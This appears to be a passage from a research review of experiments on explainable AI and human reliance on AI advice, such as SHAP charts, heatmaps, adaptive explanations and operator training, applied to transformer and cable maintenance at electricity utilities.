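Heatmaps can also draw attention away from a fault. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tracked people's eyes as they looked for faulty chocolate bars. Highlights helped when they marked the fault, but when they marked an intact bar, people spent less time searching the rest of the image and looked at the actual fault less often.

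### Which grid tasks allow such a check

The closest match on a grid is inspecting photographs of insulators and lines, which some utilities take with drones. The table compares this with other predictions that grid staff receive. The times are rough guesses.

| Prediction | What staff can check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An insulator in a photograph is cracked | The marked spot | Seconds |
| A transformer has arcing, judging by its gases | Gas levels and ratios, but not the fault itself | Minutes |
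| A line has a fault at a certain place | The line, once a crew arrives | Up to hours |
| A cable will fail next year | Its age, load and past faults, but not the outcome | Up to a year |

If an image system mistakes bird droppings for a crack, a heatmap centred on the droppings makes the mistake obvious. An inspector can confirm a marked crack by looking at one place, but if nothing is marked, she has to look at the whole insulator to be sure there is no crack. A utility that wants heatmaps to speed up inspections should therefore test them on photographs in which the system has missed a defect or marked the wrong place.

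Explaining a failure probability is much harder. Suppose a model gives a cable a 5% chance of failing next year because it is old and has failed before. An engineer can check both facts and may catch an error in the records, but she cannot tell whether 5% is right by looking at the cable. The outcome won't show whether the estimate was right either, since a cable with a 5% risk will usually survive and one with a 1% risk will sometimes fail.

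For such predictions, it makes little sense to judge each decision by what happened afterwards. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications with the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose judging whether the person relied on herself or the AI according to which was more likely to be right. For cables, a utility could compare the engineer's past risk estimates with the model's over many cables and several years.

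Additional evidence might help more than a fuller account of the model's reasoning. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study of the reasons language models give for their answers, found that answers became easier to verify only with suitable outside information. For a cable, that could be a recent test of its insulation. Senoner and colleagues call for experiments with SHAP and similar methods on structured data, which would include gas readings and cable records. Their results don't show that a SHAP chart would work as well as a heatmap.

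### Giving reasons only when trust is low

People can also need explanations more at some moments than at others. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first released in 2025) with online participants answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and then immediately learned the correct one.

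After every problem, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. If the latest rating was 4 or lower, the next piece of advice came with three or four sentences supporting it. The experiment therefore used self-reported trust rather than an estimate based on behaviour.

The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version of the science task where it overstated its confidence. Without its help, participants scored 67% on the science questions and the doctors scored 74% on the diagnoses. When a correct AI diagnosis differed from their own, the doctors rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

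When trust was low, the adaptive explanations reduced underuse by 13 to 31% and improved accuracy by 10 to 19% across the three versions of the experiment, compared with no explanations. The sum of the underuse and overreliance rates fell by 9 to 38%, so any increase in overreliance was smaller than the reduction in underuse. Most of these differences were statistically significant.

Showing explanations every time worked less well. It made the doctors less accurate, and in one version of the science task it increased underuse when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people in this condition saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them. This is quite possible, because the language model that wrote the explanations had been told to make them convincing even if the answer was wrong.

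When people's trust was above 8, the researchers instead gave them reasons why the AI might be mistaken, which reduced overreliance by 10 to 23%. In a final test with a real language model, 30 people received both kinds of explanation as their trust changed, and another 30 received neither. Underuse at low trust was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without them. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without.

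### Limits of the adaptive approach

The comparisons at low trust provide weaker evidence than a simple randomised experiment would. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but the explanations could change people's later trust and therefore which decisions counted as low-trust. The groups were also small, with 30 people for each version of the science task and 20 doctors. When the researchers calculated underuse and overreliance for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to be included.

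Participants who received an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. This pause may account for some of the benefit over no explanations, since a forced pause reduced overreliance in another experiment by the same researchers. It is less likely to account for the difference between adaptive and constant explanations, because both included the pause.

A utility would find it difficult to copy the method. Engineers might not want to rate their trust after every alert, and estimating it from their behaviour worked poorly. One of the researchers' formulas updated its estimate after each answer:

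new estimate = r × latest result + (1 − r) × previous estimate

The result was +1 when the AI was right and −1 when it was wrong, and r set how quickly the estimate changed. The estimate's correlation with people's reported trust was only 0.43. The best of five methods reached 0.51, and none identified moments of low trust well. On a grid, the formula would often have no result to use because nobody would know for months whether an alert had been right.

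Low trust may also be justified. The engineer who tested ACAT, the control-room tool, distrusted it partly because it recommended cutting off customers too readily, and more persuasive arguments for cutting them off would not have helped him. Persuading people to follow alerts makes more sense where inspections are cheap enough that following every alert is worthwhile, as at the hypothetical utility with 1,000 transformers.

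## Experiments in which explanations misled people or made no difference

Explanations can persuade people to accept advice they doubted, but can also make them doubt correct advice. At a public employment service, counsellors made worse decisions when the reasons for a prediction included one they disagreed with. In other experiments, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice more often, or did no better than people who saw none. None of the participants worked on a grid, though the counsellors' task resembled an asset manager's in one way, since they acted on forecasts that would take a year to prove right or wrong.

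### Counsellors who disagreed with a reason

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment run at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. When people register there as unemployed, a counsellor has to assess their risk of staying out of work for a year or more. A machine-learning model gave each person a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which the counsellor could keep or change.

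The researchers randomly assigned three of six job centres to show explanations. The 77 counsellors at the other centres saw only the score and the rating. The 79 counsellors at the centres with explanations also saw six SHAP features. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the risk most. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed, so they could compare the counsellors' real decisions with the outcomes.

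The researchers used the centres without explanations to find out where counsellors and the model disagreed. One analysis identified the features that drove the model's ratings, and another identified the features that led counsellors to change them. A notable disagreement was over college education, which the model associated with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the rating for graduates.

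The main results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six reasons, final ratings at the centres with SHAP were correct 3.5 percentage points less often than at those without it. When college education was among the reasons, the gap was 10.4 points wider (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 16.3), or about 14 points.

Most of the extra harm came when counsellors changed the rating. Changing a high rating meant rejecting the prediction, so in these cases the counsellors erred by using the prediction too little. After seeing college education as a reason, counsellors reported less confidence when they changed the rating and more when they kept it.

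Wan and colleagues propose that an explanation draws attention to the feature a person disagrees with and away from other relevant features, but they did not measure attention. The counsellors may have considered all the features as usual and rejected the prediction because one of its reasons looked wrong. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two accounts.

The statistics are also less certain than they look from the number of cases, because the researchers randomised only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even the most extreme difference between the two groups would have a one in ten chance of arising by luck. The paper describes no adjustment for this. The problem affects the 10.4-point figure less, because that figure compares cases within the same centres. But the pandemic began halfway through the experiment, and it may have affected graduates'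 job prospects differently from place to place.

### The same conflict over a transformer

In a hypothetical case, a model flags a transformer, and the explanation lists rising ethylene, heavy load and a refurbishment two years ago as the main reasons. The engineer believes that refurbishment makes a transformer safer, so she concludes that the model is wrong about its effect and rejects the alert. But in the utility's records, crews mostly refurbished units that were already in trouble, so the model learned to associate refurbishment with failure. If she had seen only the alert and the laboratory report, she would have noticed the ethylene and ordered another oil test.

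The refurbishment is misleading in the same way as New York's neutral cables, which crews often installed after a fire. Engineers could also mistake it for a cause, as copper and paper operators did with an important input. A utility could use the employment researchers' method to look for such conflicts before showing anyone an explanation. It would record which alerts engineers reject when shown no explanation, find the inputs that make rejection more likely, and check whether the model treats any of those inputs as signs of danger.

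The utility could then tell engineers why the model associates refurbishment with failure, which is close to what Wan and colleagues recommend. Hiding the reason would be riskier, because sometimes the engineer will be right. If the model is relying on a fire that a dispatcher recorded under the wrong manhole, the utility needs her to disagree. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can improve decisions when people have information the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot tell in advance whether a conflict will help or harm.

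### Feature importance compared with rules and counterfactuals

A different type of explanation might do better than SHAP. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two online experiments that compared types of explanation. In one, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job applicants. All of them saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw feature importance for the case in front of them, while others saw if-then rules (for loans) or a summary of how the model generally behaves (for jobs).

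When the AI was right, participants with feature importance followed it more often, with an odds ratio of 1.46. The published coefficients imply an increase from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high. In the hydraulic experiment, feature weights also did somewhat better than rules on correct advice. But the reanalysed data from both experiments had no comparison group without explanations, so the difference could mean that feature importance helped or that the alternatives hindered participants.

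The AI's stated confidence had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 2.83. Some of this effect may be due to the cases themselves, since applications with high-confidence predictions are probably easier for people to judge too.

When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature importance reduced overreliance compared with rules or summaries among people who do not especially enjoy thinking hard, but increased it among those who do. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may engage more with an explanation and talk themselves into the wrong answer. That would be a concern for engineers, but the finding comes from only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The percentages in the paper's text also do not match its regression table, so only the direction of the effect is usable.

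In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. Each person saw either no explanation, feature importance (SHAP), a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values that would lower the predicted price by €50,000, such as a living area of 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

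Participants first estimated 20 prices while seeing the model's prediction. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The gains with SHAP (0.10) and point counterfactuals (0.12) were not significant. In later trials, participants chose whether to set the price themselves or let the AI do it, and the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. That advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. This matters for utilities because their equipment records often have gaps.

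The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior. The study also did not vary the model's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the interval group knew when to choose the AI. Interval explanations are still worth testing on transformers. An engineer who read "No alert if acetylene were between 0 and 8 ppm" would know roughly where the threshold lies, which SHAP does not show.

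### Dashboards and chat assistants

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations, another used a dashboard, and a third could ask questions in a basic chat. A fourth group used a chat designed to make them compare their own reasons with the AI's, and a fifth talked to an assistant powered by a language model.

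| Display | Agreed with the AI | Errors corrected | Correct judgements kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Basic chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat comparing reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more often and keep fewer of their correct judgements. Only the basic chat clearly increased the share of errors they corrected. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group scored below the 70% that someone would have got by accepting all the advice. The chat that compared reasons did no better than the basic one, which does not support the idea that people rely on AI more sensibly when they have to weigh its reasons against their own.

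Participants with the language-model chat took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations. The chat group was also worse than the other explanation groups at identifying which features mattered most to the model. An assistant that answers every question may make people feel they understand a prediction when they do not.

The results of the drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues appear to show the same pattern, but they cannot count as separate evidence because they match those of the corresponding groups in the loan experiment almost exactly. Thirteen of the 15 averages are the same to two decimal places, as are all 15 standard deviations and all five test statistics, even though the test statistics were calculated from five groups in the loan experiment and three in the drone experiment.

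Two experiments with different people and tasks could not plausibly match this closely by chance. Only the accuracy with the dashboard and the chat differs, and it is higher in the drone experiment. Until Nguyen and colleagues explain the match, readers should set aside the accuracy gain and reliance effects they report. The evidence that people abandon correct judgements more often when they use a chat assistant comes from the loan experiment.

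### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox* reports a similar pattern among 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student diagnosed 15 cases, giving probabilities before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the researchers randomly varied whether it came with an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

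The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the harm from wrong advice. Weighting both effects by how often they occur gives a smaller figure:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9 points

By this calculation, such explanations improve accuracy on average only if the advice is right more than about 52% of the time. The hypothetical utility with 1,000 transformers gets 15 correct alerts and 35 false ones, so explanations would lead to more wrong decisions there. If its engineers responded as the students did, they would follow about 0.6 more of the correct alerts and 1.6 more of the false ones. The utility would still save about 125,000, because a failure costs much more than an inspection.

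*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated why people abandon correct judgements. The 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants received no feedback.

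On average, each participant abandoned 1.0 correct judgement after wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 errors after correct advice, so consulting the AI made their answers slightly worse overall. Matschak and colleagues then used questionnaires to trace how transparency, meaning how well people felt they understood the AI's reasoning, related to these changes. They found opposing associations with the number of correct judgements abandoned:

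directly: −0.255

through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211

through holding the AI responsible for the outcome: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

total: 0.173

People who found the AI transparent were slightly better at resisting wrong advice once the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility. But they also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with abandoning correct judgements. The link with responsibility is plausible at a utility, where an engineer might check an alert less carefully if she feels the system has taken over the decision.

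The study does not show that SHAP caused people to abandon correct judgements. The correlation between seeing SHAP and abandoning them was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. It corresponds to roughly 1.1 abandoned judgements per person with SHAP and 0.8 without. The researchers randomised the explanations but not trust or feelings of responsibility, which they measured after the task. People who had followed the AI many times might have said afterwards that it was competent and responsible to make sense of their own choices.

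### A model in which better explanations increase underuse

Unlike the evidence so far, which concerns what people did, *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in *Management Science*, works out mathematically what a perfectly rational person would do. In the model, fuller explanations reduce overreliance and improve accuracy but increase underuse.

The person has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a transformer is faulty or healthy. The AI is either reliable, in which case it is always right, or unreliable, in which case its answer is a coin flip. The person does not know which, but the explanation gives a clue: it looks convincing more often when the AI is reliable. If both conditions of the transformer are equally likely, the chance that the AI is reliable after a convincing explanation is:

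ξθ ÷ [ξθ + (1 − ξ)(1 − θ)]

Here θ is the chance, before anyone sees the explanation, that the AI is reliable. The level of explainability, ξ, is how often the explanation gives the right clue, from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (always).

The person can also investigate the transformer herself, but this takes mental effort. She does so only if she is still unsure after seeing the advice. In an invented example, the AI is reliable half the time, so its advice is right in 75% of cases. The engineer investigates unless she is more than 80% sure, and her decision is right 80% of the time when she does. The model's formulas then give these results per 100 transformers:

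| Explanation gives the right clue | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Correct decisions | Mental effort (no information = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 18.3 | 1.7 | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 18.3 | 1.7 | 80 | 89 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 3.3 | 85 | 139 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 90 | 156 |

Without an explanation, an alert makes the engineer 75% sure of a fault, so she investigates. A weak clue (60%) changes how sure she is, but never enough to stop her investigating. Her decisions are as accurate as before and take slightly less effort.

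With the 80% clue, a convincing explanation makes her 90% sure, and she accepts the alert without checking. An unconvincing one leaves her only 60% sure, so she investigates with more doubt about the alert than she would have had without an explanation. This helps her reject more false alerts, but she also rejects more of the correct alerts that come with unconvincing explanations, which causes the extra underuse. Her effort rises because the unconvincing explanations leave her with more to find out.

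Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their main model, underuse never exceeds overreliance, however good the explanations are. They also find that fuller explanations can increase mental effort most when people are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the AI. A control-room operator in an emergency could easily face these conditions.

The trade-off depends on the person knowing how reliable the AI and its explanations are, and updating her beliefs correctly. It also depends on both kinds of mistake costing the same, which is far from true when a failure costs 100 times as much as an inspection. Most importantly, it depends on the explanation being a clue to whether the AI is reliable. A SHAP chart may not be, since its contributions add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is right. The nuclear interface's warning about unfamiliar data is closer to such a clue.

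This may be why the loan and medical experiments found the opposite effect on overreliance. The medical students treated explained advice as more accurate than it was, even when it was wrong, whereas the model's rational user would have been more suspicious of it. The employment counsellors underused correct predictions, as the model would predict, but apparently because they disagreed with a reason, not because they took the explanation as a sign that the system was unreliable.

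### Why other experiments had better results

Researchers have tested a few possible reasons why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested one cause, the effort that an explanation saves, in maze experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason tested timing by comparing explanations shown only when trust was low with explanations shown every time. The medical experiment tested how the effect of an explanation depends on whether the advice is right.

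The contrast between Senoner and colleagues' circuit-board study and the employment-service study is harder to interpret because the two differed in many ways. The factory workers could check a marked spot in seconds, while the counsellors were predicting an outcome a year away. Fok and Weld would expect this difference to matter, and they argue that in most tasks, no kind of explanation makes checking easy. But nobody has varied only how easily staff can check the reasons within a single maintenance task.

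The accuracy of the AI could also account for much of the contrast. It was right on 195 of the 200 circuit boards, 70% of the loans and half of the cars, so an explanation that made people follow all advice would have helped in the factory but made little difference with the car prices. Accuracy would not explain why the factory workers also became better at rejecting wrong advice. To test how much accuracy matters, researchers would need to show the same explanations with a more accurate system and a less accurate one.

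Feedback might also explain why the results differ, though this is untested. The doctors who benefited from adaptive explanations learned the right answer after every case, while the employment counsellors and the people pricing cars did not. Feedback is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the participants pricing houses learned the true price after each of their first 20 estimates, and SHAP still gave them no clear advantage.

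Knowledge that people have and the model lacks may matter too. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* studies predictions of how long operations will take, where physicians often know things about the case that the AI does not. Similarly, a field engineer may have heard a transformer humming strangely. An explanation might help her see that the model has no information about the noise, but the experiments with loans, cars and houses could not test this because participants had no such knowledge.

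## Training given alongside explanations

Engineers may get little from a model's explanations if they have never learned to use them, so training could explain some of the mixed results. In an experiment on identifying mushrooms, explanations improved people's decisions, but a text about how the AI worked made no significant difference. Practice with feedback has had modest or unclear effects. A 2025 experiment used the explanations themselves as training. People who were told why the AI's choice was better than a common human choice later made better decisions without the AI, but they still followed its wrong advice as often as people who saw ordinary explanations. These experiments tested members of the public, so a utility would need to run its own trial to learn whether training makes explanations more useful to its staff.

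### Four kinds of training

Training can mean several things, and each would teach a transformer engineer something different:

| Kind of training | What the engineer might learn |
|---|---|
| Reading an explanation | A long bar for acetylene means the model relied on it, not that it caused the fault |
| How the model works and where it fails | The model saw few early faults during development and often labels them normal |
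| Practice with feedback | What inspectors found in past cases, after she has decided whether to believe the model |
| The maintenance task itself | How to diagnose a fault from the gas readings without the model |

A utility should choose training based on the mistake it wants to prevent. The copper and paper operators who mistook an important input for a cause needed help reading the display. An engineer who accepts a wrong "normal" prediction because the chart shows low gas levels has read the chart correctly, but she needs to know that the model misses early faults, or know enough about transformers to suspect one herself.

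Many studies train all their participants, which makes it impossible to tell what the training added. For example, every student in the hydraulic experiment practised beforehand, and the engineer who tested ACAT had a training session. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to withhold it from some participants at random.

### A text about how the model works

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, did this in an online experiment with 410 people. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew and decided which ones to pick. For each mushroom, a fictitious phone app listed the likely species, the probability of each, and whether it was edible. The predictions came from a real image-recognition model, and the researchers made sure some were wrong.

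Half of the participants also saw explanations, which were a heatmap and, for each suggested species, the most similar photograph available to the model. Separately, half received basic information about how the AI worked. The four groups therefore received explanations only, information only, both or neither.

People given explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust matched the app's reliability better. The informational text had no significant effect on decisions, and people who already knew more about AI or mushrooms did no better. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review, reports that the researchers suspected the text was too short. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account of the project, they left the text out when they repeated the experiment at an art festival in Linz, Austria, because it had not worked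 the first time. They collected usable data from 328 visitors at the festival.

A text like this could still make explanations more useful even if it had little effect on average, but that change is harder to detect. With 410 people in four equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. A change in the benefit of explanations would have to be about 0.55 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. A few paragraphs of general information are unlikely to cause a change that large.

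The photographs may also have been clear without training, since anyone can compare two pictures of a mushroom, much as the factory workers compared circuit boards. A SHAP chart of gas readings is harder to interpret, so training might matter more for transformer fault predictions than it did for mushrooms.

### Tutorials and practice

Some of the earliest large experiments on this kind of training used fake hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, taught people the patterns a model had found in reviews of Chicago hotels. For example, people who had only imagined a stay often named the city, while real guests described specific places. The tutorials consisted of written guidelines, ten worked examples or both. In each example, participants judged a review, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the words it was based on.

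In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, participants judged 20 new reviews without help after taking one of five tutorials or none. Accuracy after a tutorial was about 60%, compared with 86% for the model, and only two of the tutorials were significantly better than none. Nearly three-quarters of those who took a tutorial called it useful. That share was about 90% for the tutorial with both guidelines and examples, although it was not significantly better than no tutorial. A utility that judges its training by feedback forms could similarly overestimate how much the training helps.

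In another of the experiments, participants saw highlighted words but not the model's verdict, and half had taken a training tutorial. Training improved accuracy with each of the three highlighting methods. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in participants' scores, while the choice of method accounted for about 13%. Everyone saw highlights, so the experiment couldn't test whether training helps more with explanations than without them.

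Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 engineering students who tried the tutorials. All 12 who saw worked examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake review, and many just memorised them. Memorised signs could mislead people when conditions change. "Chicago" may be a warning sign in a review of a Chicago hotel, but a guest at a New York hotel might mention Chicago to make a real comparison. An engineer who memorises that a certain gas level indicates a problem could similarly misjudge a transformer of a different design.

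The model had classified all ten tutorial examples correctly, so participants practised recognising its patterns but not its mistakes. Training about mistakes has had some success. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief session on how a model may perform worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance on the model for such data. It also quotes a more cautious conclusion from *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022), that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on models more appropriately.

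An experiment by He and colleagues tested practice with feedback and also varied whether people saw explanations. The 249 online participants answered six logic questions, did four practice questions and then answered six more. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six and on two of the four practice questions. During practice, half of the participants learned the right answers and, if they had made a mistake, why their choice was wrong. The others did the same practice questions without feedback.

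Overall, the feedback did not significantly change how well people relied on the AI. The researchers then looked separately at people who had overestimated or underestimated their own scores on the first six questions. These are the results for those who received feedback:

| | Overestimated themselves: before → after | Underestimated themselves: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
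| Errors corrected after correct advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Correct judgements kept after wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The researchers suggest that practice helped overconfident people but may have made underconfident people feel superior to the AI. Luck is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Someone who scores unusually well on six questions has probably underestimated that score, and will probably do worse next time with or without feedback. The reverse applies to people who score badly. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as one would expect from luck alone. A fair test would compare these groups with people who misjudged themselves in the same way but practised without feedback.

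The explanations highlighted the five phrases most important to the AI, but they did not clearly make practice more effective. Among overconfident people who received feedback, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlights and did not change without them, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The difference may be due to chance, or the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real benefit.

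A later experiment, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), asked people to look for an AI system's errors before using its advice. The researchers expected this "debugging" to improve reliance, but it did not among their 234 participants. People who see an AI's mistakes can become more suspicious of it without learning which advice to doubt.

### Explanations that teach the task

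People can also learn from explanations while they work. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) measured this learning in 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help from an AI that was right on ten of them, and then five more alone to test what they had learned.

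One of the characters, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation gives resistance training as the choice many people would make, then explains that pilates is better for flexibility. The researchers predicted the common choice with a second model, which they had trained on earlier participants' unaided answers.

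| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct during the 14 questions | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a common choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | – | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

These percentages are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. Participants learned significantly more from the contrast with a common choice than from ordinary explanations, a gain equivalent to about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. It is less clear whether the contrast had to be with a common choice, because the results with a random choice and with the person's own choice were not clearly different from those with the common choice.

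The comparison with the group that had no AI is weaker. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI, which may have made those groups look better. This problem should matter less for comparisons between types of explanation.

A maintenance version could predict the diagnosis an engineer would probably reach with the Duval triangle and explain why the model's diagnosis differs. If the engineer would expect overheating but the model predicts arcing, the explanation could point to the high acetylene. She might then recognise the same pattern in the next laboratory report.

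### Why skill matters when the AI is wrong or absent

Better skills did not protect participants from the AI's mistakes in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it. The way the researchers created the wrong advice may partly explain this. The AI recommended a plausible wrong exercise and, in the version with a common choice, contrasted it with another wrong exercise. Similarly, an explanation of why a transformer has arcing rather than overheating could distract an engineer from the possibility that the transformer is healthy.

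Skill should still help in principle, because an engineer can keep a correct judgement only if she made one in the first place:

share correct when the advice is wrong ≈ share she would get right alone × share of correct judgements she keeps

Suppose a model misdiagnoses 100 transformers. An engineer who would diagnose 30 of them correctly on her own, and who keeps 60% of those correct judgements after seeing the model's diagnoses, gets 18 right. If training raises her unaided score to 50 and she still keeps 60%, she gets 30 right without becoming any better at deciding when to trust the model. A study of training should therefore report how many correct judgements people started with, as well as the percentage they kept.

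The final questions in Buçinca and colleagues' study came without AI, so they show how people might cope when a system is unavailable, but not whether those who had learned more would reject more wrong advice. A utility could be without AI advice after a software failure or when it buys a type of transformer the model was not trained on. Skills can decline unnoticed while a system works well. The paper describes an earlier case in which accountants' loss of skill was noticed only after they stopped using software that had managed fixed assets for years.

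How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so asking staff would not show whether they are learning. A utility could instead ask engineers to diagnose a few past cases each year without the model.

### What power engineers say they lack

Some power engineers say they do not know enough about AI to start using it. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (Yin, She and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people who work on or study power and energy, including ten industry engineers. Three-quarters had used AI in a project in the previous two years. The most common obstacle, reported by 48%, was a lack of background knowledge or not knowing where to start, followed by unsuitable hardware (40%) and trouble setting up software (29%).

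Only six respondents considered standard teaching examples, such as recognising handwritten digits, very relevant to power systems. Respondents asked for examples with realistic grid data and for evidence of reliability. Thirty-four said they would use a hands-on course designed for power systems, and another 15 said they might.

These answers are about building and running models. A field engineer who receives an alert does not need a powerful graphics processor, but she may need to know how often such alerts are false. Yin and colleagues did not ask about that in their survey, which they conducted to support the design of their own course. The survey included only ten industry engineers, so it is also weak evidence of what utility staff want. The request for realistic examples probably applies to maintenance staff, since they could practise on examples from their utility's own transformers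 and learn about mistakes they are likely to meet.

### A two-by-two trial for a utility

A utility could test training and explanations together without putting equipment at risk by using past oil samples from transformers that engineers later inspected. It would randomly assign half of its engineers to training, then have every engineer judge some cases with explanations and some without. This would give four conditions: neither, explanation only, training only and both.

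The training should be useful with or without an explanation, because otherwise the condition with training but no explanation would be pointless. Practice with feedback would work. Engineers could judge 20 past cases, half of them with a SHAP chart, and then learn what the inspectors had found. The model could be wrong in eight of the 20, provided that the trainers say mistakes are much rarer in normal use. The other engineers would judge the same 20 cases without learning the outcomes, so both groups would spend about the same time practising.

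In the main test, each engineer would judge 60 new cases. The organisers would choose them so that the model's prediction was wrong in 12, six with an explanation and six without. This 80% accuracy would be close to that of the best transformer model that Chan and colleagues tested. The wrong predictions should be the model's real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier to spot. A similar model that predicted each of Chan and colleagues' 639 records after training on the others would probably make about 130 mistakes, enough to give different engineers different ones. The selection should include false alarms, missed faults and cases where the explanation looks sensible but the diagnosis is wrong.

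Engineers might learn from the charts and apply the lesson to cases without them. To limit this, the organisers could put all of each engineer's cases with charts in one half of the session and choose the order of the halves at random. They could then check whether the first halves alone give similar results.

Responses to correct and wrong predictions should be scored separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations produced a small overall gain but did not help participants reject wrong advice, which they overruled in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without.

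Invented results show what a utility should look for:

| Condition | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 80% |
| Explanation only | 52% | 82% |
| Training only | 55% | 79% |
| Both | 72% | 84% |

The interaction is the difference between the benefit of explanations with training and their benefit without it:

interaction = (both − training only) − (explanation only − neither)

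For wrong predictions, the interaction is (72 − 55) − (52 − 50) = 15 percentage points, because explanations help trained engineers by 17 points and untrained ones by only 2. For correct predictions, it is (84 − 79) − (82 − 80) = 3 points, so the improvement does not come from rejecting more predictions regardless of whether they are correct. If trained engineers with explanations accepted only 64% of correct predictions, the interaction would be −17 points, and the training would have taught them to distrust any prediction that came with an explanation.

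The results could also show that training works just as well without explanations. If "training only" and "both" had the same scores, the utility could train its staff and leave out the charts.

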